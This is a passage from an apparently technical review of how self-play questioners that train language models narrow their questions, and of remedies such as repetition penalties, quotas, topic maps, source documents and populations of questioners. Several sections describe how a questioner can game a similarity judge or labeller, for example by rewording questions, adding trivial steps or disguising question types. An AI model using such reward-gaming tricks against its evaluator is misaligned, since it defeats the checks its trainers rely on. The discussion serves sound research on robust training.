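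A questioner can therefore return to a type occasionally while losing little reward, but a type that dominates the batch receives almost no reward. In the toy case, with a model that never makes a mistake, the mix settles at about 22% date questions and just under 20% of each other type, which is more even than under R-Zero's penalty. The scale of the uncertainty reward also no longer affects the mix, because R-Quest multiplies that reward by one or zero instead of subtracting a penalty from it.

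Most of R-Quest's advantage must come from recognising repeats, not from this rule. If the model detected only half the matches, dates would still settle at 36% of the output. If it detected only one match in 22, as BLEU would with 22 equal clusters, dates would make up 94% and the rule would barely help.

The rule can also leave the questioner with little to learn from. The toy case has only five types, so every type is common. About five questions in six would earn nothing, and in nearly half of the groups of four, no question would earn anything. With 100 equally common types, the rule would reject only about 8% of the questions. It therefore suits mathematics, which has many kinds of exercise, better than a domain that a designer has divided into a few broad types.

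R-Quest's questions were much less concentrated than R-Zero's. In the fifth round, the five largest types made up 24.0% of the solver's training questions, compared with 69.0% for R-Zero. R-Quest also checks whether questions are valid, which could account for some of this difference. But when the team changed only K, raising it from 8 to 16, the share of the five largest types in the fourth round fell from 30.0% to 16.8%. The novelty check is therefore probably responsible for at least part of the effect.

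GPT-5.6-Sol sorted the questions by type for these measurements, while the small base model judged them during training. The questioner therefore could not have learned to exploit GPT-5.6-Sol's particular errors. However, both models used almost the same definition of a question type, so the measurements tested R-Quest on the kind of variety it was built to produce.

The solver's mathematics scores were lower with the stricter setting, K = 16. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that this setting suppressed harder versions of familiar exercises as well as repeats.

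R-Quest also drops the memory that R-Diverse introduced, comparing questions only within the current batch. A questioner could therefore write a varied set in one round and nearly the same set in the next. This repetition would not show up in the share of the five largest types, which is measured separately for each round. Drawing some of the eight comparisons from earlier rounds might fix this without requiring more judgments.

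### Can a questioner evade any measure?

The main objection to all these methods is that no measure of similarity captures every difference between questions, and training will find the differences that raise the reward. A new story is enough to avoid a penalty based on BLEU, and moving the same exercise from a bakery to a space station might be enough to avoid one based on text embeddings. If the measure compares programs, the questioner can add a final step, such as asking for the remainder when the answer is divided by 7. A fixed language model may have weaknesses that are harder to predict, such as phrases that make it answer "different". Hosking and Riedel's "who in anglicans ?" shows that a questioner can learn to satisfy another model with text that no person would accept.

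Supporters can reply that evading the penalty only has to be harder than writing a different question. A language model can easily reword a question, which is why BLEU is such a weak measure of repetition. Changing the program that solves the question is harder, and the designer often wants that change. Adding a step with remainders is trivial the first time, but the questioner can't rely on it for long if the memory fills up with programs that end the same way.

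A measure that changes during training is also harder to exploit. OCNR's detector changes with the solver, so a trick that works in one round may fail in the next, whereas a trick that works on R-Quest's fixed judge would keep working.

The experiments are too short to show whether the penalties keep working. In R-Diverse and R-Quest, the questioner trains for only five steps per round, and the published measures of repetition cover five rounds, or 25 steps in total. The penalties clearly reduced repetition over those steps, as judged by models that had no part in the reward. OpenSIR's extended run was much longer, and its range of problems narrowed again despite the reward for distance. Its steps aren't directly comparable, because one model plays both roles, and its measure is weaker than R-Diverse's or R-Quest's. But the result is a reason to doubt that 25 steps are enough to expose the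 loopholes in R-Diverse's and R-Quest's penalties.

Measures of repetition can also make the opposite error and treat useful questions as repeats. This matters more for summaries than for mathematics. "In what year did the factory open?" and "In what year did the mayor resign?" are the same type of question, but they test different facts, and a summary can contain one and omit the other. A measure based on the task, here finding a year, would penalise the pair, while one based on the subject would let the questioner ask only about years without penalty.

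Nobody seems to have tried these penalties on a questioner trained against summaries, but the earlier example gives some idea of their effect. Questions about dates and figures earned 0.9 in that example, and questions about causes earned 0.2. Assuming perfect recognition of the two types, R-Zero's penalty would leave dates and figures at 85% of the questions, because a deduction of at most 1 can only partly offset a gap of 0.7. R-Quest's rule would bring them down to about 55%. Both percentages follow from the rewards, the form of the penalty and the decision to count dates and figures as a single type, not from any judgment about what a reader of the summary needs to know.

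## The case for setting the mix from outside: quotas, topic maps and source documents

Entropy bonuses reward randomness, and repetition penalties reward questions that differ from one another. Both depend only on what the questioner writes, so if it has never written a question about why something happened, neither signals that such questions are missing. Some designers conclude that the range of questions has to be set from outside, by a list of question types, a map of problems that people wrote, or a collection of documents. The reward can then shape the questions within each part of the range, but it has much less influence on how many questions each part gets.

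### Drawing the type first

The strictest version is a hard quota, in which a program draws a question type and prompts the questioner to write a question of that type. In the toy case, where date questions earn a reward of 0.5 and the other four types earn 0.4, equal quotas give an average reward of 0.42. A questioner that writes only date questions gets 0.5, so guaranteeing coverage of all five types lowers the average reward by 0.08.

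Setting a minimum share for each type lowers the average reward less. If every type must make up at least a share f of the questions and date questions make up the rest, the average reward is 0.5 − 0.4f. With a minimum of 10%, date questions rise to 60% and the average is 0.46. The physics system by Hu and colleagues sets such a minimum for each of its eight question families.

Setting the mix from outside lowers the average reward more when the gap between the rewards for different question types is larger. In the one-page summary example, questions about dates and figures earned 0.9 and questions about causes earned 0.2, so splitting the questions evenly lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.55. But much of the lost reward came from pointing out missing dates that no one-page summary could hold, so a designer who wants a useful test of the summary may not mind losing it.

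Quotas also change what the questioner learns. If the prompt names the type, GRPO compares questions about causes only with each other, so they aren't penalized for earning a lower average reward than other types. The questioner keeps getting useful comparisons for every type, including any it would otherwise have stopped asking. A repetition penalty can't ensure this after a collapse.

### Filling a quota badly

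A quota fixes the share of each type, but the questions within a type can still narrow. Suppose that "In what year was X founded?" gets slightly more reward than other date questions. The same process that lets one type take over the output then repeats within date questions, and soon they all ask for a founding year. Date questions still make up exactly 20% of the output, so counting types doesn't reveal the problem. The designer can split dates into finer types, but the list gets longer and many documents won't have material for every entry.

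The questioner may also write something other than what the prompt asked for. If a labeller, a model that sorts questions by type, checks for this, the questioner can learn to write questions that it mislabels. For example, "What percentage fall in sales caused the factory to close?" reads like a question about a cause, but its answer is a figure. In the summary example, a real cause question earns 0.2 on average. Suppose a disguised figure question earns 0.9 if the labeller accepts it and nothing otherwise. Disguised questions then earn more on average if the labeller accepts more than 22% of them, so it has to reject at least 78%.

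Finally, the list itself has to suit the documents. An experiment with a fixed set of prompts shows how badly this can go wrong.

### Five prompts, the same passages

Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, examined a method called self-study, in which a language model writes questions and requests about a document and answers them. The results then teach another model the document's contents, or compress them into a compact memory. For each exchange, a program picks a random stretch of the document and one of five prompts, all equally likely. The prompts call for

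- a factual question,
- a request for a summary,
- a request to put information into a set format,
- a question about a practical use, or
- an opening for a creative conversation.

This is a hard quota over five question types. The questioner is only prompted, and no reward changes its weights, so reinforcement learning can't cause any concentration in its questions.

Alimaskina and colleagues had a language model mark the passages that each question relied on. Coverage rose quickly and then levelled off, as later questions kept returning to the same passages. One collection, the records of ten patients, contains about 114,000 tokens. Even with the standard 65,000 exchanges for that collection, no question relied on 14% to 25% of the text, depending on the model. Some of that text may have contained nothing worth asking about, but even within one prompt, much of the text was either untouched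 or used many times.

They also found that different prompts led to the same passages. The Jaccard overlap, the amount of text two sets share divided by the amount they cover together, ranged from 0.55 to 0.68 on a single research paper and from about 0.39 to 0.46 on two longer collections. These figures are hard to interpret because two prompts that each covered a random 60% of a document would already have an overlap of 0.43 without any shared preference. The repeated use of some passages while others went untouched is better evidence of concentration.

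The clearest failure came from a made-up table with 60 rows and 10 columns. The questioner wrote 5,000 questions from each prompt, and the same model judged whether the table supported them.

| What the prompt calls for | Cells reached, out of 600 | Questions with no basis in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 504 | 0.5% |
| Summary | 385 | 47.8% |
| Set format | 187 | 62.9% |
| Practical use | 19 | 56.4% |
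| Creative conversation | 0 | 90.4% |

For this document, setting equal quotas to ensure variety would leave just over half of all the questions with no basis in the table. The factual prompt alone would cover most of the cells and produce almost no unfounded questions.

The quota also did not control which passage the questioner chose, and superficial features affected that choice. In one test, Alimaskina and colleagues picked short, inconspicuous paragraphs and put a banner above each one calling it the most important passage. The share of questions that relied on the marked paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. In another test, they inserted copies of a block of fake web markup, full of invented identifiers and figures, throughout the documents. Averaged over six models, the share of questions about the fake block ranged from 53% to 85% across the collections.

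Two changes to the procedure reduced this. The first was to request four questions at once, each about a different aspect of the text. The second was to assign each question a particular sentence, with the preceding text as background.

| Share of questions about the fake block | Research paper on its own | Patient records | Set of 16 research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 85.3% | 52.6% | 61.8% |
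| Four different questions at once | 75.4% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
| One assigned sentence per question | 52.9% | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Assigning the generator sentences to ask about is also a quota, but over places in the document instead of types of request. It worked much better than asking for variety. Its main drawback, as Alimaskina and colleagues note, is that questions about single sentences may miss relations that span several. For a summary, that could restore the original bias, because a date usually fits in one sentence, while an explanation of why a factory closed may take a page.

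### A map of topics

Mishra uses a softer kind of quota in a system called Prism. It takes the 128 topic clusters that served for the audit of R-Zero and pays the questioner more for problems in clusters it has neglected. The reward for a question is

g(p) × (1 + w·exp(−n / n̄)),

where g(p) is a score for difficulty, n is a running count of questions in the same cluster, n̄ is the average count over all clusters, and w is a weight, which Mishra sets to 5. The difficulty score depends on p, the share of the solver's answers that match the majority. It is highest when p is 0.75, falls to 0.375 at p = 0.5, and is zero outside the range from 0.5 to 0.9.

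Take one cluster with a tenth of the average count and another with three times the average:

| Cluster | Multiplier | Reward at p = 0.5 | Reward at p = 0.75 | Reward at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare (n = 0.1 n̄) | 5.52 | 2.07 | 5.52 | 0 |
| Common (n = 3 n̄) | 1.25 | 0.47 | 1.25 | 0 |

A question from the rare cluster gets a higher reward, even at the edge of the permitted difficulty range, than an ideally difficult question from the common cluster. But because the bonus multiplies the difficulty score, a question that is far too easy gets no reward, however unusual its topic. Adding the bonus to the score instead would still reward such questions.

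The counts carry over between rounds, and each questioner update multiplies them by 0.99 before adding the new questions. A full run has only 24 updates, so the first batch still has about four fifths of its original weight at the end. The questioner therefore gains little by leaving a topic and returning to it later, which should discourage mode cycling. The extra work adds only 2.4 minutes to a 145-minute round.

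If each type in the toy case had its own cluster, and the toy rewards replaced the difficulty score, the mix would settle at about 26% dates and just under 19% for each other type. This mix is slightly more even than the one R-Zero's repetition penalty would produce with perfect clusters.

A soft quota does not guarantee that every question type survives, however, because the multiplier only ranges from 1 to 6. In the summary example, a question about dates and figures earns 0.9 before the multiplier, and a question about causes earns 0.2. If each type had one cluster and the questioner wrote only about dates and figures, that cluster's count would be twice the average, because the average includes the empty cluster. The multiplier would then be 1.68 and the reward 0.9 × 1.68 = 1.51. A cause question would get the largest possible multiplier and still earn only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so causes would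 disappear from the output. With many more clusters, the count for dates and figures could rise much further above the average, and their multiplier could fall low enough for cause questions to survive.

On mathematics, Prism's questions fell into 107 of the 128 clusters, compared with 89 for the untrained model. The Gini coefficient was 0.66, down from 0.81, and the ten largest clusters held 42.4% of the questions. The entropy was 5.81 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 56 clusters. Training therefore made the questions more varied, the opposite of what the audit found for R-Zero.

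It is unclear how much of this came from the reward, because Prism also starts each round's questioner as a copy of the latest solver, whereas R-Zero continues from the previous questioner. A fresh copy doesn't carry over the earlier questioners' training, so it might write more varied questions even without the bonus. Mishra tested the two changes separately for their effect on the solver's accuracy, but gives the questions' spread over clusters only for the full system.

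The map also provided both the training reward and the measure of variety. The questioner visited more clusters after training, which shows that the reward worked but not that a person would find the questions more varied. Mishra acknowledges this and suggests checking with a different embedding model or a measure that uses no embeddings.

A fixed map misses whatever the original set lacked, and it counts a problem that combines two topics towards only one of them. Mishra proposes letting clusters split or appear during training, but a map that followed the questioner's output would no longer be fully independent of it. The map also supplies only the regions. The reward sets the aim of using them all equally, so a cluster built from a few odd problems gets the same weight as a large and important one.

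For a questioner that tests summaries, the more serious problem is that covering many topics does not ensure a variety of question types. "In what year did X happen?" can be about a factory, a war or a football club. If the clusters followed subject matter, a questioner could cover all of them by asking only for years.

### Drawing the document

A collection of documents can also supply a range of questions. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a single language model to act as both questioner and solver. For each question, the system draws a passage at random from 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half on general subjects. The questioner reads the passage and writes a question and an answer taken from it. The solver must answer without seeing the passage.

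Writing questions from source documents, as SPICE does, solves two problems of R-Zero. R-Zero's questioner gets the same prompt every time and can keep returning to polynomials, while each SPICE prompt contains a different text. SPICE also compares the solver's answers with an answer from the passage instead of only with one another. The questioner's reward is highest when half of the solver's eight answers match the passage's answer, so a question that merely confuses the solver earns the highest reward only if the solver still gets it right about half of the time.

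The questioner chooses between a multiple-choice question and one with a short typed answer, such as a whole number, a formula or a phrase. Its instructions limit phrases to three words, which rules out most explanations as typed answers, for the same reason that SimpleQA's rules did. Multiple choice still allows questions about why something happened, because the answer is a single letter.

Changing the source documents changes what the solver learns, which supports the idea that designers can steer self-play from outside. After training on mathematical documents alone, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4% on mathematics benchmarks and 29.8% on general reasoning. With general documents alone, it averaged 44.4% and 37.0%. A mixture of the two gave intermediate scores of 50.6% and 35.0%.

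Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixture is best, with an average of 44.9% compared with 43.2% for mathematical documents alone. But the eleven benchmark scores they list for mathematical documents average 45.0%, which would make the two about equal. Their comparison of question formats has the same discrepancy. They report 43.7% for typed answers alone, but the listed scores average 45.1%, slightly above the figure for both formats together. These experiments show that the choice of documents matters, but not that the more varied choice was better.

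Liu and colleagues did not measure how varied the questions were. They print two questions that the model wrote from the same passage, about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. The one from early in training asks for the Moon's diameter. The later one describes an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and asks how far away the star is. It takes several more steps to answer, and the model has clearly learned to write harder questions. But both answers are measurements printed in the passage, so this pair gives no sign that the questions became more varied in type.

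Question types may also narrow within each document. Drawing passages at random keeps the questioner from choosing which documents to ask about, but training still compares questions about the same passage. If date questions receive higher rewards than cause questions on most passages, the questioner will learn to ask for dates regardless of the passage, and 20,000 documents could produce 20,000 questions about different years.

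### Varied documents, one kind of question

*CasePlay* (2026) tests this possibility on medical case reports, which describe a single patient from first symptoms to outcome. Its questioner reads a report and writes a multiple-choice question, which the solver answers without seeing the report. Part of the questioner's reward applies the usual uncertainty reward curve to the share of correct answers, and the rest comes from the solver's ratings of the question's quality. The training set has 4,281 reports, so the subject matter changes constantly.

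Before training, the questioner extracts up to four "knowledge points" from each report, which then stay fixed. Each prompt contains the whole report and one point to ask about, and the system takes the points in turn. One example concerns a woman with chronic gut inflammation. Its four points lead to questions about what a biopsy would show, what the diagnosis is, why her symptoms returned when the dose of a drug was lowered, and which drug to try next.

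Without the knowledge points, 64.5% of the questions were about diagnosis, and the other 35.5% were split among mechanisms, findings, explanations and treatments. With the points, the five types were more balanced. This is one of the few measurements of question types for a questioner that works from documents and trains on a reward. It is fairly direct evidence that a varied collection is not enough, because the questioner asked mostly about diagnosis even though the collection covered thousands of different patients.

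The reward may not have caused this imbalance. The 64.5% covers all the questions from training, and there is no separate figure for the questioner at the start. Diagnosis is also the most obvious thing to ask about in a case report, and the questioners that Alimaskina and colleagues studied concentrated on a few passages even without a reward. The result is therefore stronger evidence for an outside constraint than for any particular explanation of narrowing.

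*CasePlay* also measures how much of each report the questions use. A separate language model split every report into facts, about 48 on average, and identified which ones each question used. A report's coverage at a given point in training is the share of its facts that at least one question had used by then.

| Method | Share of each report's facts used |
|---|---|
| SPICE, as run for *CasePlay* | 0.33 |
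| Knowledge points in turn | 0.42 |
| Knowledge points at random | 0.40 |
| Knowledge points favoured by the solver's accuracy | 0.32 |

Going from 0.33 to 0.42 means using about 20 facts from a typical report instead of 16. The difference can't all be credited to the knowledge points, because SPICE also differs in using one model for both roles and having no quality ratings. Every method left more than half of the facts unused, although some of those facts would probably make poor exam questions.

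The last three rows are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in how points are chosen. Taking points in turn does slightly better than drawing them at random. This is expected because the system writes four questions per visit to a report, and four random draws from four points cover only 2.7 different points on average.

The final row is the most relevant to the case for outside control. Here the system favoured points on which the solver's average accuracy was closest to one half, so the uncertainty reward again influenced the choice of subject. Coverage fell to 0.32, which erased the whole advantage over SPICE. *CasePlay* attributes this to noisy estimates of accuracy, which concentrated the questions on a few points. The size of the drop is puzzling because the preference was mild. Under the published formula, even the most favoured of four points could be drawn at most 48% of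 the time. The drop is consistent with the argument for fixed quotas, but the figures have no error ranges and the experiment would be worth repeating.

The questioner itself extracts the knowledge points, so they are independent of the reward but still depend on the model. Any point it overlooks will never be the assigned subject of a question. The reward also doesn't depend on whether a question is about its assigned point, so the questioner could in principle drift back to asking for the diagnosis each time. The four questions that compete in a group are about four different points, so training reinforces questions about the points that earn higher rewards. The balanced mix suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale, perhaps because the prompt was clear enough and training was short enough.

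Listing more points per report raised coverage from 27% with one point to 42% with four, but eight points raised it only to 43%. SPICE achieved higher coverage with no points than the 27% reached with one, so a quota with too few entries can apparently narrow the questions further.

A questioner that tests summaries would need a list like this for every source document, because a varied collection of documents doesn't make the questions about any one of them more varied. But a fixed list has the same problem as questions written in advance, since the summary writer can learn to cover only the points on it. *CasePlay* notes that a fixed list can't adapt as the models improve, and suggests adding and removing points during training. If the questioner's reward determined which points to add, however, the questions could narrow as before.

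## The case for several questioners

Entropy bonuses, repetition penalties and quotas all leave one questioner facing one solver. Another remedy is to vary the opponents. Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, trace the problem to systems in which one network both writes and answers the questions. In their account, the network settles on questions that it can reliably write in a valid format and answer, and it stays there because the same weights write the questions and determine how hard they appear. They use separate models for the two roles and train several of each against one another. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, make the related point that a generator and an evaluator with shared weights have correlated biases.

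Using separate networks for the questioner and solver is not enough to keep question types varied. R-Zero already does this, yet all three audits found that its questions were narrow. The case for several questioners therefore depends on what the additional opponents contribute.

### Training against past opponents

The idea of varying the opponent comes from games. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why a program that trains only against its latest version may never improve. In rock-paper-scissors, such a program can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock indefinitely, with each version beating the last and none of them better overall. Mode cycling in a questioner follows a similar pattern.

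Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, breaks the loop by training each new version against an even mixture of all the earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

DeepMind extended this method to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of twelve agents that regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents. Over 44 days the league produced almost 900 players. Three main agents played against themselves and against past players, most often those that were hardest for them to beat. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents,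 to find their flaws, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The system occasionally reset exploiters to their starting point, a network trained to imitate human players, so that they might find different strategies.

Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents. An agent trained only against itself reached a high rating but was more forgetful, as measured by its lowest win rate against its own past versions. Later systems mix different kinds of opponent. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, one of the training methods plays 80% of games against the current agent and the rest against stored versions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of opponents from the agent's own past and the rest from 20 fixed racers. Four of those racers learned to drive fast laps without regard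 to opponents, and the other sixteen came from separate training runs. The paper's reason for adding the fixed racers is that an agent's past versions have similar strategic tendencies. For the same reason, a single questioner's past versions may not provide much variety.

Fictitious play would also need a zero-sum game for its convergence result to apply, and the uncertainty reward does not create one. A strictly adversarial questioner and a summary writer do play a zero-sum game. In the one-page summary example, the summary has room for 10 of the report's 65 facts, and the questioner earns 1 whenever it asks about a missing one. If the questioner favours some facts, the writer can keep those, so the questioner's safest strategy is to ask about all 65 equally often. The writer's safest strategy is to keep 10 facts at random. At this equilibrium, the questioner wins 55 times in 65, or about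 85% of the time, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

At that equilibrium, 92% of the questions are about dates and figures, and summaries contain, on average, fewer than one of the five causes. Fictitious play would stop the two models from cycling in response to each other, but it would settle on a bad summary because the reward counts every missing fact equally.

### Networks with several generators

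Researchers working on generative adversarial networks also tried using several generators at once, hoping that if one covered only some of the clusters in the data, others would cover the rest. But Ghosh, Kulharia and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-Agent Diverse Generative Adversarial Networks* that generators trained in the same way against the same discriminator may all learn to produce similar samples.

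In one method, the discriminator must both tell real images from generated ones and identify which generator made each generated image. This pushes the generators towards recognisably different outputs. *Multi-Generator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) achieves a similar effect with a separate classifier, and rewards each generator for images that the classifier can tell apart from the other generators' images.

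Ghosh and colleagues tested their method on the kind of three-digit images that Metz and colleagues had used for unrolling. An ordinary network with one generator covered 712 of the 1,000 combinations. Several generators without the identification task covered 700, and three generators with it covered 890. On an easier set of digit images, extra generators helped slightly even without the task, covering 997 combinations compared with 980 for a single generator. But in both tests, adding generators worsened the match between the generated and real distributions unless the discriminator also had to identify them.

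Designers also have to choose the number of generators. *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) notes that fixing the number suits tasks where the number of clusters is known in advance. The number of question types rarely is. The identification task may also transfer badly to text. If one questioner begins every question with "Find" and another with "Determine", a classifier can tell them apart perfectly even if both ask about polynomial division.

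### How PopuLoRA works

PopuLoRA applies these ideas to language models. It starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model for programming, whose weights stay fixed. Four questioners and four solvers share this base, and each has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights tens of megabytes in size. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used the tasks of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model both writes and solves programming problems. The questioner writes a short Python program, and the solver must work out a missing input, a missing output or the function itself.

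At each training step, the system pairs every questioner with a solver. It rates all eight adapters with TrueSkill, a rating system for head-to-head games, and favours pairs that look evenly matched. Each questioner then writes 72 problems, 24 of each kind. This is a hard quota, so the reward cannot change the balance between the three kinds of task. A program that fails to run, or gives different results on different runs, earns the questioner −1. For a valid problem, let ρ be the share of the paired solver's eight attempts that succeed. The questioner's reward is

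1 − ρ if ρ > 0, and 0 if ρ = 0.

The zero discourages impossible problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which is highest when p is about 0.26. The uncertainty reward peaks at an even split of answers, so PopuLoRA pushes its questioners towards harder problems. It also has an independent check on the answers, because a computer can run the program.

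Every ten steps, the system removes the weakest quarter of each group. With four adapters per group, that is one questioner and one solver. The ranking uses a cautious estimate of skill, so an adapter with few matches can also lose its place. A new adapter made from one or two of the strongest replaces each one removed. Some new adapters are mutations of a single parent, with noise added to its weights or some of its components deleted. Others combine two parents, for example by taking each layer from one or the other. Creating them requires no retraining. In separate tests they took 10 to 20 steps to recover their parents' level of reward, so a new adapter may face the next round of removal before it has caught up.

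### From easy programs to harder ones

The baseline was a single adapter that wrote problems and solved them, trained with the same reward for the same number of steps. Its solve rate rose steadily and levelled off near 100%. Its programs also became simpler on all four measures that Creus Castanyer and colleagues tracked: nesting depth and the number of branching paths, lines of code and variables. At step 100, one program only multiplied a number by three.

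The reward may explain why a questioner trained to write difficult problems writes easy ones. Once the solver succeeds every time, all valid problems earn 0 and broken ones earn −1. The questioner can then learn only to avoid broken programs, and short, simple programs are the safest.

In the population, all four measures of complexity rose over training. The solve rate went up and down, fastest on problems with a missing output. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe this as an arms race, in which questioners find harder problems, solvers catch up, and questioners move on. The rising complexity and the solvers' better results on outside benchmarks support this explanation. But mode cycling would also make the solve rate oscillate. The published comparisons match solvers and questioners from the same point in training. Testing late solvers on problems from early questioners would help separate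 the two explanations.

The printed examples exaggerate the contrast because Creus Castanyer and colleagues chose the most trivial of the baseline's valid problems at that step, the multiplication program, and compared it with a population program of median complexity. The population's printed program at step 100 is also slightly less deeply nested than the one at step 5, although single examples are weak evidence of a trend.

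The evidence on variety is weaker than the evidence on difficulty. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used the four complexity measures to divide program structures into 4,096 cells, then tracked how many cells each system had filled. The baseline levelled off early, while the population kept filling new cells for all 200 steps. But the population's four questioners wrote up to 57,600 problems in that time and the baseline up to 14,400, so the population would probably have filled more cells even if each questioner had been no more varied than the baseline. The two curves also come from different counts, since the baseline's curve shows the total number of problems in its archive divided by 4,096.

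The cells also don't correspond to question types. Adding a loop and two variables to a program can move it to a new cell without changing the task, and two very different tasks can share a cell if their programs have similar structures. A population that kept writing longer versions of a few exercises would therefore score well.

### One pair or many

Creus Castanyer and colleagues varied only one part of the design, the population size. With one questioner and one solver in separate adapters, the solve rate no longer levelled off near 100%. The oscillations became stronger with four of each, and stronger again with eight. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes mainly from separating the two roles. By that account, the other adapters, the pairing and the replacements contribute less than the paper's title suggests.

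Separating the questioner from the solver may not always help. In the R-Zero runs by Dineen and colleagues, the two were separate, and the questions still became too easy by the second round. R-Zero differs from PopuLoRA in its reward, its subject and its lack of an answer key, so both results can be right. PopuLoRA shows that a separate solver can stop a questioner from drifting towards trivial problems, but not whether the questioner then asks many kinds of question.

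### Why numbers alone are not enough

In the toy case with five question types, however many questioners train against the same fixed solver, each does best by writing only date questions. Balduzzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for games. Adding an agent that behaves exactly like an existing member of a population, or like a mixture of members, does not expand what the population can do, just as adding a second copy of scissors to rock, paper and scissors does not.

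Different opponents can bring variety. Suppose there are four solvers, each weak at one type:

| Reward for a question about | Dates | Names | Numbers | Places | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Solver B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Solver C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Solver D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.40 |

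If each questioner always faces the same solver, one will ask about dates, another about names, another about numbers and another about places. If the system keeps changing the pairs, each questioner faces every solver in turn and learns from the averages in the last row, which are the same for all four. Raising Solver A's date reward to 0.52 would then be enough to move all four questioners to dates. PopuLoRA draws new pairs at every step. It also gives each questioner and solver a single number as a rating, so it can match a strong questioner with a strong solver but not a questioner about places with the solver that is weak at places.

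Different starting points help only when the highest-reward question types have similar rewards, because each questioner can then settle on whichever of those types it produced most at the start. If one type's reward stayed higher, all the questioners would eventually move to that type. PopuLoRA's questioners probably start out nearly identical, because its adapters share one base model and such adapters normally have no effect on the model until training begins. Random sampling and later mutations then move the questioners apart.

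Replacing losing questioners with copies of the winner can also narrow the range of questions. If one questioner asks about dates and wins more matches than the three others, and each cull replaces one loser, all four will be asking about dates after 30 steps. Mutation makes the copies inexact, but they still inherit most of what the winner learned. AlphaStar's resets had the opposite effect because they returned an exploiter to a network that had learned from a wide range of human play.

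The most direct method is to penalize overlap between questioners. If each question's reward is reduced by its type's share of the four questioners' combined output, the combined mix of types settles at the same point as a single questioner's did under R-Zero's penalty with perfect clusters. Individual questioners can be much narrower than that mix, which does no harm if every solver gets questions from all of them. PopuLoRA has no such penalty, and its reward depends only on whether the program is valid and how often the solver succeeds.

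PopuLoRA therefore offers changing opponents and some random divergence. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report no run with the replacements switched off or the pairs fixed, so their experiments can't show how much either contributes. They cite the spread of TrueSkill ratings as evidence that the adapters specialised, but ratings differ whenever some adapters are stronger than others. Uneven solve rates against different questioners are better evidence, though they could also reflect how hard the questions were. The adapters performed similarly on outside tests, where the paper describes them as generally strong reasoners rather than narrow specialists.

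### Scoring a summary with several questioners

When several questioners score an artifact, their narrowness is less of a problem if they are narrow in different ways. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) argues that when strategies beat one another in cycles, results against one type of opponent can't establish how strong a strategy is. Likewise, if the current questioner asks only about dates, a high score for a summary shows only that its dates are right.

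A designer could instead save the questioner after each round and draw every question from a randomly chosen saved version. In the earlier example of mode cycling, the questioner asked about dates, names, numbers, places and then dates again. After the fifth round, the latest version would ask only about dates, while questions drawn from all five versions would be 40% about dates and 20% each about names, numbers and places. The summary writer could then no longer raise its score by dropping everything except dates. Unlike a stored list of questions, old questioners can also write questions about new documents, and storing them as adapters takes little space.

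The pool still wouldn't ask about causes, because no version ever did. Saved versions can only preserve question types that appeared at some point in training. To add a missing type, a designer would need questioners with different rewards, assigned question types or different base models, as the racing system did when it added drivers trained on a different objective.

How questioners are drawn from the pool also matters. Leagues for games favour the opponents that still beat the agent. *FootsiesGym*, for example, weights each stored opponent by the square root of its estimated win rate. In the one-page summary example, if one questioner asks about dates and figures and wins 90% of the time, and another asks about causes and wins 20% of the time, this rule would draw 68% of questions from the first. A weight proportional to the win rate, as in AlphaStar's league, would draw 82%. An opponent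 that keeps winning a game reveals a weakness the agent can fix, but the first questioner would win mostly by asking about dates that no one-page summary could hold, so an even draw would be better.

Drawing evenly from the pool can still favor some question types if the pool fills up with near-copies. With eight saved versions that ask about dates and two that ask about causes, 80% of the questions would be about dates. Balduzzi and colleagues count two agents as different only if their results against opponents differ. A designer could adapt this by comparing which missing facts each questioner finds across a set of summaries, and counting versions that find the same facts as one.

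No published system appears to score summaries this way. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested one base model on tasks that a computer can check, and they acknowledge that their results may not carry over to weaker checkers. A summary questioner usually depends on a language model to judge the answers. If that judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of bad question, every questioner in the pool can learn to write it. Adding more questioners would then make the mistake look like a consensus without correcting it.

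## The case that narrowing is not the main fault

Some results suggest that designers should worry less about narrow questions, which all the remedies so far try to correct. Training against a solver may widen the range of questions by itself, invalid questions may do more harm than repeated ones, and a reward for useful questions may make a separate measure of variety unnecessary.

### Does adaptation widen the questions?

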